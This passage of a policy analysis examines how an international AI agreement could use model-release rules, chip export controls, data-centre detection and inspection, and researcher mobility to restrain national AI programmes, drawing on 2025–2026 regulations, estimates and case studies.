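The agreement would also give outsiders a reason to publish strong weights, and that incentive would grow the more carefully others held back. If Alibaba and Moonshot withheld their best models, governments that had been building on them would turn to whoever still published strong ones. The UAE already offers K2 Horizon, and Abu Dhabi has the money to train something bigger.

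A breach of a ban on releasing models above a set capability level would be easy to detect, because a developer cannot offer a model to the public in secret. The ban would need far less inspection than a limit on compute, since a country can hide a training run. Inspectors would still be useful for detecting private transfers between governments, which leave no public trace. But detecting a public release would not undo it, because one published model above the set level makes that capability available everywhere. The parties would have to persuade a likely publisher beforehand not to release the model.

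Only a few governments would need persuading at any given time. SEA-LION and Switzerland's Apertus are far too weak to matter. South Korea, the UAE and France, where Mistral is based, are the most obvious candidates, and the list would grow as cheaper training allowed other programmes to reach the threshold. Under a rule tied to a fixed level of dangerous capability, each government would know in advance when it would need to join. China's top-ten test could not provide that notice, since a national model might reach a dangerous level without ever ranking among the ten best.

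A release rule would do less for an agreement that aims to limit frontier training, because a laboratory can train a stronger model and never publish it. The rule would mainly affect developers behind the frontier. If the United States and China halted frontier training, the next developer would have to catch up on its own, and it would have much further to go if the strongest models of the preceding year had not been released.

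## How much leverage do AI chips still give?

A rule on publishing models does not cover a laboratory that keeps its best model private, but that laboratory still needs chips. A frontier training run uses tens of thousands of them. Proposals for limiting AI, including the Scher draft, therefore usually begin with hardware. But most national programmes need far fewer chips than a frontier laboratory, and it is hard to stop them from getting small numbers.

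### Who makes AI chips, and who has them

An advanced AI chip depends on a near monopoly at almost every stage. Nvidia designs most of these chips. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, puts Nvidia's share of the world's AI compute at more than 60 percent. Its share of the chip market is higher, at 85 percent, probably because Google and Amazon also use chips of their own design. TSMC in Taiwan fabricates almost every leading AI chip on machines that only ASML can make. Nearly all the fast memory that sits beside the processor comes from three companies, SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States.

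Almost all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging, the step that joins processor and memory in one unit, so Epoch AI could use customs records to estimate where they went. Its *Geopolitics of AI* reports that since 2022 about 72 percent of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself, leaving about 18 percent for all other countries. The American share reached 78 percent in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成* (何, 2026). China has about 18 percent of the chips by number, so its average chip is a little over half as powerful as the world average.

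These figures show where the chips are, not who owns them. Epoch AI also found that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. They run data centres in many countries, so they own some of the 18 percent outside the United States and China too.

A country can train its own model with a tiny share of the world's AI chips. Stanford HAI counted 17.1 million H100-equivalents worldwide. SK Telecom trained South Korea's A.X K1 on at most 1,536 chips of about H100 speed, less than one ten-thousandth of that total.

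### How American law reaches a chip made in Taiwan

Export law normally covers goods that leave a country's own territory. The US foreign direct product rule also covers products made abroad with certain American technology or software, or with equipment derived from American technology, even if they never enter the United States. Nearly every advanced AI chip falls under the rule because TSMC's factories contain American machines and chip designers use American software.

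In 2020, Washington applied a version of the rule to the Chinese company Huawei. TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders, although both companies are foreign and the chips would have gone from Taiwan to China. Another version has specifically covered advanced computing chips since October 2022, and Morrison Foerster notes that the November 2026 regulation kept its worldwide scope.

American rules cover a TSMC chip on its way to Seoul or Paris, but the buyer there doesn't need a licence, because Washington requires one only for certain destinations and users. Many of the most capable national programmes are in countries where buyers don't need one.

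American law can also restrict chip exports where local law does not. In June 2026, unauthorised exports of AI chips to China were not a crime in Taiwan, according to The Business Times' *Taiwan eyes curbs on AI chip sales to China* (2026). Taipei was considering curbs to match the American ones, but its leaders were uncomfortable about restricting an industry that had made Taiwan's stock market the fifth largest in the world. TSMC obeys Washington mainly because it depends on American machines and customers. An agreement without American backing would have had little to rely on in Taiwan, where most of the chips are made.

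### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export-control agency, issued a regulation on 16 November 2026 that took effect three days later. Among other changes, it formally ended most of the AI Diffusion Rule, the Biden administration's attempt to manage the spread of AI chips worldwide.

BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) sorted countries into three tiers. Close allies could buy freely, and countries under American arms embargoes could buy almost nothing. Most others, including Switzerland and Singapore, each got an allocation equivalent to about 50,000 H100s through 2027. Chips sold under an ordinary licence would have counted against the host country's allocation, while vetted companies would have had their own. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s a year per buyer were exempt, which would have covered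 SK Telecom's whole cluster. Even the broadest chip control any government has written would therefore have let a middle-tier country train a model like A.X K1 without asking permission.

Industry and American partners protested, and the Trump administration never enforced the rule. Two narrower controls have replaced it. Sellers now need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, which the US government thinks have "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). Sales to companies with American headquarters are exempt as long as the exporter files monthly reports. Singapore could therefore keep renting Nvidia chips from Amazon, as it did for the first SEA-LION models, but a Singaporean agency would need US approval to buy the same chips. The rule makes renting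 easier than owning for these five countries, though renting leaves them more dependent on the United States.

The second control deals with renting. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, explains that BIS had taken the position in 2009, and again in 2014, that selling computing power over a network was not an export. A Chinese company that could not import Nvidia chips could therefore legally use them in a Malaysian data centre. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, Lennart Heim, a researcher on AI hardware, pointed out that a user of AI chips "can dial in remotely".

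Suppliers now need a licence, anywhere in the world, if they know that their chips will go into a data centre providing "significant" compute to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Significant means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, or TPP. Morrison Foerster adds several details that make evasion harder:

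- Data centres that share work over a network as a single system count as one.
- The control still applies if the owner starts serving Chinese customers after buying the chips.
- Putting a controlled American chip inside a foreign-made server does not free it from the rule.

Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence, until mid-February 2027. Recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt.

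### What 760 chips can do

TPP measures a chip's speed, adjusted for the precision of its arithmetic. It is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers involved. An H100 does about 989.5 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is

989.5 × 16 ≈ 15,800.

The threshold of 12,000,000 therefore equals the combined TPP of about 760 H100s, or about 330 of Nvidia's newer B200s, which have a TPP of about 36,000 each.

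At 40 percent of 10¹⁵ operations per second, 760 H100s together perform about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per second and complete 10²⁴ FLOP, the level above which the Scher draft bans training, in about 38 days. The sixteen chips that the draft would leave undeclared would need about five years. The table makes the same assumption about speed for four clusters:

| Chips of H100 speed | Example | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to match Kimi K2.5's training (5.8 × 10²⁴) |
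| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | Largest undeclared cluster in the Scher draft | 5 years | 29 years |
| 112 | France's Adastra2 | 8 months | 4 years |
| 760 | US licence threshold | 38 days | 7 months |
| 1,536 | SK Telecom's final cluster for A.X K1 | 19 days | 4 months |

Chip speed is the least certain input. At the faster speed that Scher and colleagues assume, the 38 days would fall to roughly two weeks. But in SK Telecom's 73-day run, the chips averaged between a fifth and a third of full speed. At a quarter of full speed, 760 chips would need about two months.

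Under any of these assumptions, a Chinese company may rent enough American compute without a licence to complete in one season a training run that the Scher draft would ban for everyone. The same chips would need more than ten years for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, so the threshold makes sense if Washington wants to keep Chinese companies from training frontier models on rented American hardware. It was apparently never meant to stop them from training a model like Kimi K2.5.

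The threshold is even looser for inference. A company could rent 700 chips at each of several unconnected data centres and stay below the line at every one. Scattered chips are awkward for training a single model, which requires them to exchange results constantly, but they can serve separate users well. By the earlier estimate for Kimi K3.1 Pro, 760 chips could serve about six million fairly heavy users a day under ideal conditions.

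### Smuggled, Chinese and rented chips

Smuggling has already far exceeded these numbers. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China illicitly through 2025. Its median estimate, 660,000, would be roughly a third of all the compute in China. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz) reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Countries often record the same trade differently, so the gap suggests smuggling but doesn't prove it. American officials also suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of passing on Nvidia chips. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia.

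Leaky controls can still serve American strategy, since China remains far behind in total compute. Keeping a particular state from training at all, as a safety agreement might try to do, would be much harder. If controls worldwide missed one chip in a thousand, about 17,000 H100-equivalents would get through, enough for eleven clusters the size of SK Telecom's. A smaller country might not smuggle chips as well as China, which is unusually rich and determined and has a huge electronics trade to hide shipments in, but it would also need far fewer.

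Buying Chinese chips is a second way for countries to avoid this leverage. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps about 1 percent by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has an estimated 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Chinese laboratories are short of chips themselves, which leaves little to export.

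Even small Chinese exports might be enough to equip a good number of modest national programmes, though, if Beijing considered the influence worth the loss to its own companies. If Nvidia supplies ten million H100-equivalents in a year, about as much as it had supplied in total at the time of Stanford HAI's count, Chinese exports of one percent as much would be 100,000, enough for some 65 clusters like SK Telecom's. Meituan's LongCat-2.0 shows that Chinese processors can also handle very large training runs. The US has tried to discourage buyers. In May 2025 BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world could break American export rules, because Huawei had probably made them with American technology. That threat matters much less to a ministry that already expects American sanctions than to a bank with a New York branch.

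Renting is the third route, and the November rule closes it only for companies with Chinese or other embargoed owners. Bresnick (2026) points out in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that the infrastructure behind America's lead in chips and cloud services also helps Chinese models spread. A Malaysian or Brazilian company can download a Qwen model, run it on Nvidia chips and sell the service to local customers without involving a Chinese company. If the company bought its chips legally, American chip controls do not restrict which model it runs or whether it removes the model's safeguards.

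### Falling compute needs

Even a perfectly enforced limit on chips would weaken over time, because developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown, 2023) examines the combined effects of falling hardware prices for a given speed and algorithms that get more from each operation. Both trends produce an "access effect", in which more actors can afford to reach a given capability, and a "performance effect", in which everyone gets a better model for the same money. The biggest spenders also get better models, so they can keep pioneering new capabilities while old ones spread.

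The two effects fit in a short formula. If algorithms become *g* times as efficient every year, a developer with training compute *F* can match what a leader achieves today with compute *L* after

*t* = ln(*L*/*F*) / ln *g* years.

If *F* is the 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP of A.X K1, *L* is 10²⁶, and *g* is 3 (the estimate Scher and colleagues cite), the lag is about three and a half years. The leader's algorithms improve just as much in that time, so its lead stays the same if it still has fifty times the compute. A cutoff from new chips would widen the gap. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, if a country bought no chips for three years, its cluster would fall to about a sixteenth of its former size relative to quarterly world sales.

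The same arithmetic gives a much gloomier result for a fixed level of capability. Sixteen chips would take five years to train a model with 10²⁴ FLOP. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, in three years the same sixteen chips could train an equally capable model in a little over two months. To keep covering the same capability, the American threshold of 760 chips would have to fall to about 250 after one year and 30 after three, when it would cover university laboratories.

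Recent evidence suggests that *g* = 3 may be too cautious. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think, a model with 32 billion weights from the American non-profit Ai2, matches xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer weights, thanks only to cleaner and better-chosen training data. Small models often do better on public benchmarks than in private tests, as DeepSeek V4 Pro did, so the true efficiency gain is probably smaller. McCandlish's disclosure about how little compute most of Anthropic's 2026 models took also suggests that *g* = 3 may be too cautious.

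The observed lag between open and closed models is further evidence that denying a state chips delays it by less than a simple comparison of clusters suggests. If the leading closed models used about ten times as much compute as the open ones, the formula with *g* = 3 predicts a lag of about two years, but testers find three to eight months. Compute figures for closed models are uncertain, and a real ratio smaller than ten may explain part of the difference. The rest is probably because followers learn from leaders through published methods and distillation.

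Chips therefore give an agreement much more leverage to keep a state behind the moving frontier than to keep it from a fixed dangerous capability, such as the hacking skill of today's best models. Denying a state chips can keep it well behind for as long as the denial lasts, but can only delay when it reaches that capability. A state that is content to download a model with the capability needs only enough chips to run it. Pilz and his colleagues draw a similar lesson and want the leading developers, who will usually reach a dangerous capability first, to test for it and share what they find, so that governments can prepare defences before it spreads.

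### Who holds the leverage now

Washington has more leverage from AI chips than any other government, and uses it against China. The November rule, as quoted by Johnson, is meant to make it harder for companies from "countries of concern" to use American chips to train advanced models. BIS (2026) describes the rule as closing a way around existing limits on physical shipments and as part of promoting American technology around the world. Neither statement sets any condition on how safely a buyer develops its models. American chip law would not stop a South Korean or French laboratory from recklessly training a model on Nvidia chips.

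The controls also change with American commercial and diplomatic interests. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved sales of some chips to China, including Nvidia's H200, from presumed refusal to case-by-case review. In November, the government tightened the rules on renting chips. BIS says the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November rule, which is unusual for an export regulation. The Treasury also leads the AI talks with Beijing, so the officials who would negotiate a safety agreement already help set the chip controls and could offer to relax them.

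Other governments hold parts of the supply chain, and the US has been organising them. In December 2025 the State Department launched Pax Silica, a political declaration on securing the supply of everything from minerals to finished AI systems. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, Israel and Australia signed at the start, the UAE and Qatar joined in January 2026, and India followed in February. The Netherlands and Taiwan, which are both essential to making advanced chips, took part in the launch but didn't sign. In November 2026 the Financial Times reported a further accord between the US and eight partners, according to EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026). The partners want to protect AI technology and supply networks from risks involving China. The word "safeguard" is therefore misleading, as the report doesn't mention risks from the models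 themselves.

Analysts who want a wider coalition tend to share that goal. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, argues that AI infrastructure will shape the global balance of power and that democracies have a narrow window to pull ahead. A coalition built to pull ahead might be able to enforce safety rules later, since it would include the suppliers needed to do so, but its members would have a reason to exempt themselves.

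### What safety conditions would require

American law probably already allows safety conditions on chip exports. The Commerce Department can attach conditions to an export licence and has done so for security reasons, including for chips bound for the Gulf. A safety condition could require a buyer of more than, say, 760 H100-equivalents to report training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and to have an outside evaluator test a model's hacking skill before publishing the weights. This would cover clusters the size of SK Telecom's but miss Adastra2 and every ministry that fine-tunes a model on a few dozen chips, so it would need a companion rule on model releases.

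Licences give leverage only over buyers who need them, and most of Europe, Japan and South Korea do not. Extending the requirement to them would revive the most unpopular part of the Diffusion Rule, which American partners resented because it ranked them. BIS set a precedent that might help in December 2024, when it extended the foreign direct product rule to more foreign-made chipmaking machines but exempted countries such as the Netherlands and Japan that ran comparable controls of their own. A similar exemption for safety could let governments that adopted the common conditions and enforced them themselves keep buying chips without American licences. That would suit governments whose sovereign AI programmes began as a defence against American discretion. Taiwan, which had no criminal penalty to enforce in June, would need new legislation.

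Export conditions also don't cover the roughly three-quarters of new AI compute that stays in the United States, where frontier laboratories use much of it. If Washington required Abu Dhabi or Seoul to report their training runs while American companies with fifty times the compute reported nothing, other governments would reasonably see the conditions as protecting the American lead. The US would have to accept similar rules at home, through legislation or binding agreements with its companies, before it could present chip conditions as safety policy.

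Threats against whole countries would need rethinking too. The Commerce Department has said it will watch for governments that tolerate evasion, and Stan lists import restrictions, new licence requirements and trade blacklisting among the possible penalties. Such penalties could deter a state from hosting a forbidden training run if they were used to enforce a shared agreement. But as long as they serve one country's rivalry with another, each use gives other governments a reason to look for another supplier.

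That supplier would most likely be China, so the conditions would hold only if China attached them to Huawei's exports as well. China has little reason to do that while American controls target its own companies. The obvious offer would be to relax those controls somewhat, perhaps in exchange for China accepting the same reporting and testing. The United States would then have to choose between slowing China's AI industry and getting China's help in restraining the industry in other countries.

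## Can data centres be found, inspected and made subject to conditions?

A condition on chip sales is of little use unless someone can check, after delivery, where the chips are and what they are used for. Satellites already provide some of this information for the largest data centres. But most national programmes run on clusters that would fit in an ordinary commercial building, and checking those depends on purchase records and the host government's cooperation.

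### What outsiders can see

AI chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, so a large site needs bulky equipment to supply power and remove heat. Satellite images with half-metre detail show a long flat-roofed hall, a substation, rows of backup generators and cooling towers with fans several feet across, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. The study mainly covers sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts (MW).

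Images are good for following construction. Khazna, G42's data-centre company, announced in April 2025 that the steel structures of its 100 MW site in Ajman, in the UAE, were complete. But a photograph from 3 April showed unfinished foundations, and the steel neared completion only around August, though Khazna may have meant something else by "complete". In Memphis, aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines at xAI's Colossus site when its permits covered 15, and xAI began to remove the extra ones after public complaints. Images are less useful for finding unknown data centres or following ones that are already running.

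Epoch AI estimates a site's computing power from its cooling equipment. In September 2025 its researchers counted 121 chillers at Colossus 2, a newer site in Memphis, and calculated that they could cool about 200 MW of equipment. A company filing gave 210 MW for the first group of chips (Epoch AI, *Colossus 2*, 2026). By September 2026 Epoch AI's database covered an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI compute (Epoch AI, *AI data centers*). But its researchers find sites largely through company announcements, news reports and social media (Epoch AI, *Methodology*), so this coverage is poor evidence that outsiders would find a site whose owner did not publicise it.

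### Where visibility fades

In *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), Raymond Koopmanschap and Otto Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, put the limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 MW, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. A site of that size usually has large water-based cooling equipment, which looks odd beside a building of only 2,000 square metres. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or a supermarket. A hundred H100-equivalents fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning. In one test, a program that classified satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 MW and missed all the smaller ones, though there were only four. Intelligence agencies may do better than this public research.

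As sites get smaller, electricity records become less useful at about the same rate. A utility can easily spot a steady 10 MW load, although smelters and cryptocurrency mines look similar. A 0.1 MW load is hard to pick out among millions of commercial customers. Purchase records can help find smaller sites. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further tracing to leave about a million unaccounted for, which would roughly limit the size of any hidden cluster. They could not rule out an actively hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

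Most national clusters are at or below the limit of detection. The power figures for the three smallest in this table are estimates based on 1 kilowatt per chip of H100 speed and 1.9 kilowatts for each of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, derived from an estimate by the analyst firm TrendForce in Gulf Today's *UAE to build the world's largest set of AI data centres* (2025). The figures for Colossus 2 come from Epoch AI.

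| Cluster | Chips | Power | Visible to satellites as a data centre? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Colossus 2, United States | Equal to 1.475 million H100s | 1,246 MW | Yes |
| Stargate UAE, first phase | About 100,000 Blackwell | 200 MW | Yes |
| Abu Dhabi Sovereign AI Cloud | More than 4,000 Blackwell | About 8 MW | Borderline |
| SK Telecom's cluster for A.X K1 | 1,536 H200 | About 1.5 MW | Probably not |
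| Adastra2, France | 112 MI300A | About 0.1 MW | No |

Small clusters can still matter to a whole country. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, says 1 MW is enough for a mid-sized national-language model that serves the whole population, according to the IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center*.

Satellites could help enforce a ban on training runs above roughly 10²⁶ FLOP, but not one much lower, because smaller runs need fewer chips. At 40 percent of full speed, about 80 H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in a year, 800 could reach 10²⁵, 8,000 could reach 10²⁶ and 80,000 could reach 10²⁷. Of the four treaty proposals with training limits that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, two set the ban at 10²⁷, one at 10²⁵ and the Scher draft at 10²⁴. Better algorithms will lower any sensible limit, and developers may be able to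 train one model across several small sites.

War could also make large sites harder to monitor. In March 2026 Iranian missiles and drones damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE, and a month later Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a target. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that planners are redrawing the campus as a network of smaller sites, some underground. Reuters could not establish whether the UAE had approved the plan. Satellite images would show less of such sites, and their owner would have a reason for the design other than avoiding inspection.

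### Checking chips the owner has declared

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips from the factory because searching for hidden sites is so uncertain. If every new chip went to a monitored site, inspectors would only need to search for the chips that owners already had when the agreement began. The methods differ in how ready they are and how much information they expose.

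| Method | Readiness | What the host reveals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chip declarations and purchase records | In use for some exports | Number, type and owner of chips |
| Timed replies from the chip | Prototype, with a commercial version in development | Approximate location |
| Random return of chips | Untried, but needs no new technology | That particular chips are in the country |
| Site inspections and cameras | Possible now | Layout, equipment and security arrangements |
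| Accounts of computing time | Needs new rules and auditors | Customers and how much they use |
| Re-running work, secure processors | Research | Possibly code, data and weights |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Possible now | Whatever employees know |

The first step is declaration, which an auditor checks by taking a random sample of chips and tracing their serial numbers through contracts, shipping papers and warehouse records. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) rates this method as weak by itself because people can forge documents. Export filings also record what a company has shipped over the years rather than what is in a building today. BIS already requires certain approved foreign data centres to keep inventories and report twice a year, and an agreement could copy that rule.

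To confirm a chip's location, a server at a known place sends it a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a genuine reply within five milliseconds means that the chip is at most 500 kilometres away. Avellar and Grunewald rate the method highly and estimate that a network of such servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Nvidia is developing a version for its Blackwell chips. The Chip Security Act, a bill that would require some form of location check on exported chips, passed a committee of the US House of Representatives unanimously in March 2026. Scher and Thiergart are more cautious, because anyone who extracted the key could fake a location. They assume that the opponent is a well-resourced government with physical access to the chip, as would be the case for a national cluster. The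 method also cannot track chips that are still in a warehouse.

A cheaper method is to ask owners to send in specific chips, chosen at random, within a day or two. If one chip in twenty is missing, 60 requests have a 95 percent chance of including at least one missing chip (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). If only one in a hundred is missing, the same confidence takes about 300 requests, so the method is better at catching large diversions than small ones. In Avellar and Grunewald's version, owners would send the chips to an American embassy, but an international agreement would need a more neutral destination.

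Inspectors can visit a data centre to count the chips, check that they work and install cameras. Scher and Thiergart think such visits could start immediately. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose that inspectors also check building plans for hidden rooms. Visits take a lot of labour and show only what a site is like on the day, and a determined host can deceive inspectors. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with smuggling chips to China, in a scheme that allegedly included staging an inspection. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) treats ordinary inspections as deployable now, but cites an assessment that the most demanding audits, designed to expose active deception, are not yet feasible.

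### Checking what the chips do

An auditor can estimate a cluster's total work by multiplying the number of chips, their peak speed, the share of that speed they achieve, and the time they run. For SK Telecom's 1,536 chips, at a quarter of 10¹⁵ operations per second for 73 days, that gives

1,536 × 10¹⁵ × 0.25 × (6.3 × 10⁶ seconds) ≈ 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

which is close to the estimate for the finished model. An auditor with the cluster's logs and electricity bills could therefore tell that SK Telecom had enough compute for a run above the Scher draft's limit. The total does not show whether the chips trained a model or answered questions for millions of users.

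Telling these apart is still mostly a research problem. A trusted third party could repeat a sample of the declared work and compare the results, but the two sides would first have to agree on a data centre that neither suspects of leaking secrets. Another option is to give groups of, say, 128 chips fast connections to each other and very slow ones to the outside, so that they could serve users but not contribute efficiently to a large training run. Scher and Thiergart think this needs only minor changes to existing technology, and inspectors would not have to see any code. They also discuss sealed processors that sit beside each chip and check its work, and estimate that one version would take less than two years to design and test.

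For an agreement on misuse, the model may matter more than the cluster. Some Nvidia chips can run a program in a protected area where neither the model's owner nor the tester sees the other's data. A government could therefore, in principle, let outsiders measure its model's hacking skill without handing over the weights. Scher and Thiergart expected simple versions of such tests soon, but doubted that existing chips could withstand a state trying to break the protection.

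Whistleblowers may reveal work that monitoring of equipment misses. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) proposes asylum for whistleblowers and their families, and rewards modelled on those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which offers informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. But a small project has few employees who could report it, and some important work needs very little equipment. Developers made about half of the algorithmic innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with fewer than eight H100-equivalents, and Scher knows of no method that could find every cluster that small.

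### Checking a cloud's customers

Data centre operators that rent out chips can also be asked about their customers. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that sellers of chips or computing time collect a customer's ownership records, the names of its executives and its intended use, and compare them with sanctions lists. For large orders, an auditor would check that the stated use fits the business, and would question, for example, a small biology laboratory that wanted an unusual amount of compute. Cloud companies could report each large customer's total FLOP twice a year. They would have to share information with each other, as banks do to detect fraud, because a customer can divide its work among several providers.

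The American rule of November 2026 on remote access makes some of these checks necessary, since whether a supplier needs a licence depends partly on who the data centre's customers are. But the checks mostly identify the customer, not the model it runs. Avellar and Grunewald also acknowledge that some of the most worrying uses, such as weapons development, may not need exceptional amounts of compute.

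### The Gulf deals

The UAE is the clearest example of a country pursuing a national ambition under another country's conditions. In May 2025 the American and Emirati governments announced a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi and a framework for cooperation, with G42 leading the consortium, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). The White House said the UAE had promised to bring its national-security rules closer to America's and to prevent diversion of American technology.

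G42, whose chairman is the UAE's national security adviser, is building the first gigawatt, called Stargate UAE. EnterpriseAM reported that OpenAI and Oracle operate it. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 Blackwell chips. Both had to meet security and reporting requirements, which the announcement did not describe in detail. G42's allowance would fill about a third of Stargate's first 200 MW, although American operators can obtain their own licences.

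Deliveries followed gradually. By May 2026 the UAE had received a first batch of advanced chips, according to Wccftech's *200MW of US-UAE's Jointly Planned 5GW AI Campus Is Coming Online Soon*. In July Washington approved much larger purchases after the UAE had helped the American campaign against Iran, according to *США разрешили ОАЭ массовые закупки передовых ИИ-чипов* (Авдеев, 2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal. *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* (Kamel, 2025) reported that planners expected to complete the first 200 MW, 4 percent of the planned campus, in that quarter. In early December Khazna announced that it had finished the two buildings, and Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* describes the site as entering its commissioning phase.

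Saudi Arabia is at an earlier stage. Humain plans more than 6 gigawatts of data-centre capacity and wants to raise an initial $2.5 billion from investors, according to Al-Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026). The company says the work is on schedule despite the war.

### Could safety conditions travel the same way?

The publicly announced conditions cover diversion, security and reporting, but none limits how capable or dangerous a model may be. Safety conditions could still be added, because the chips come in batches under licence and American companies run the machines. The operator, which already knows how much compute each customer uses, could be required to report large training runs and have models tested before release. G42 is also developing a framework to make the use of compute more transparent to the partners in Pax Silica, the American-led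 supply-chain group. An agreement could build on that framework if it recorded what customers trained as well as who they were.

These conditions would be strongest while most of the campus is still unbuilt, since Washington can withhold future chips more easily than it can recover those already delivered. They would not cover a model that an Emirati institute trained elsewhere. The July approval could also make them harder to enforce. A government that received its chips in return for military help may expect Washington to overlook a safety breach, and Washington may not want to lose an ally over one.

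Chatham House advises countries that align themselves with a superpower to put access guarantees and the grounds for suspending them in a formal agreement. If safety breaches were one of a few listed grounds, the host country would know what it had to do to keep its access. The list would also need to bind Washington, or the host would still fear losing access for unrelated reasons.

### Who would inspect a national cluster?

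National ownership removes much of this visibility. Washington can ask Oracle about its operations in Abu Dhabi because Oracle is an American company. SK Telecom runs its own chips, and nobody in the United States has its logs. Avellar and Grunewald think that tracing chips owned by a foreign company may be impractical without formal cooperation between governments, because it would require access to the company's records and perhaps visits to its sites. Koopmanschap and Barten leave such obstacles out of their analysis but acknowledge that they may become a constraint before the technical limits do.

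A government that built a cluster for independence has good reasons to refuse inspectors. They would see how the site is protected, and checking the work done there might expose citizens' records or the model itself. Under the Scher draft, some inspectors would be American and Chinese, from the countries whose influence the cluster was supposed to limit. Emirati planners have discussed placing the most sensitive military computing inside mountains, and they are unlikely to admit foreign inspectors. Refusal would be weak evidence of a breach, because a government that was complying might also refuse.

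National agencies could do much of the inspecting instead. They have legal powers of entry, and what they learn stays in the country. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Scher and colleagues' proposal already relies on domestic police as well as intelligence services to locate chips. Britain, Singapore and South Korea also have officials who work on AI safety. The weakness is that a government would be checking a project it had paid for and promoted, and in Britain a single department would do both the promoting and the checking.

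Scher argues that searches would probably need international authority, to prevent both lax self-policing and overreach by foreign governments. A judge accepted by the host country could approve them. The Chemical Weapons Convention goes further and lets members demand an inspection of any site at short notice, which the host country cannot refuse, but no member has ever used this power.

National agencies could do the routine checks, while an international team received their reports and had the right to visit sites. The CNAS index lists only a little over a hundred infrastructure projects, so a small team could visit every declared site each year. Getting governments to consent would be much harder than finding staff, and they would be more likely to agree if the far larger American and Chinese sites were on the same inspection list.

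## Does control over skilled people give leverage?

A government that has model weights, chips and a data centre still needs people who can use them. States compete to hire these people, and some also limit where they may travel or what they may teach. Such measures give leverage over a national programme only if the programme needs people it cannot find at home.

### Where the researchers are

Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, published in September 2026, treats authors at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, as a sample of the field's best researchers. Damien Ma and Binyi Yang traced more than 10,000 of the 25,677 authors from the 2025 conference and found 41 percent working in China, up from 27 percent in 2022, and 34 percent in the United States, down from 46 percent. The remaining quarter work in other countries, which would be about 6,400 people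 if the traced authors are representative. The method misses people in company laboratories who have stopped publishing, so it may understate the American share at the frontier.

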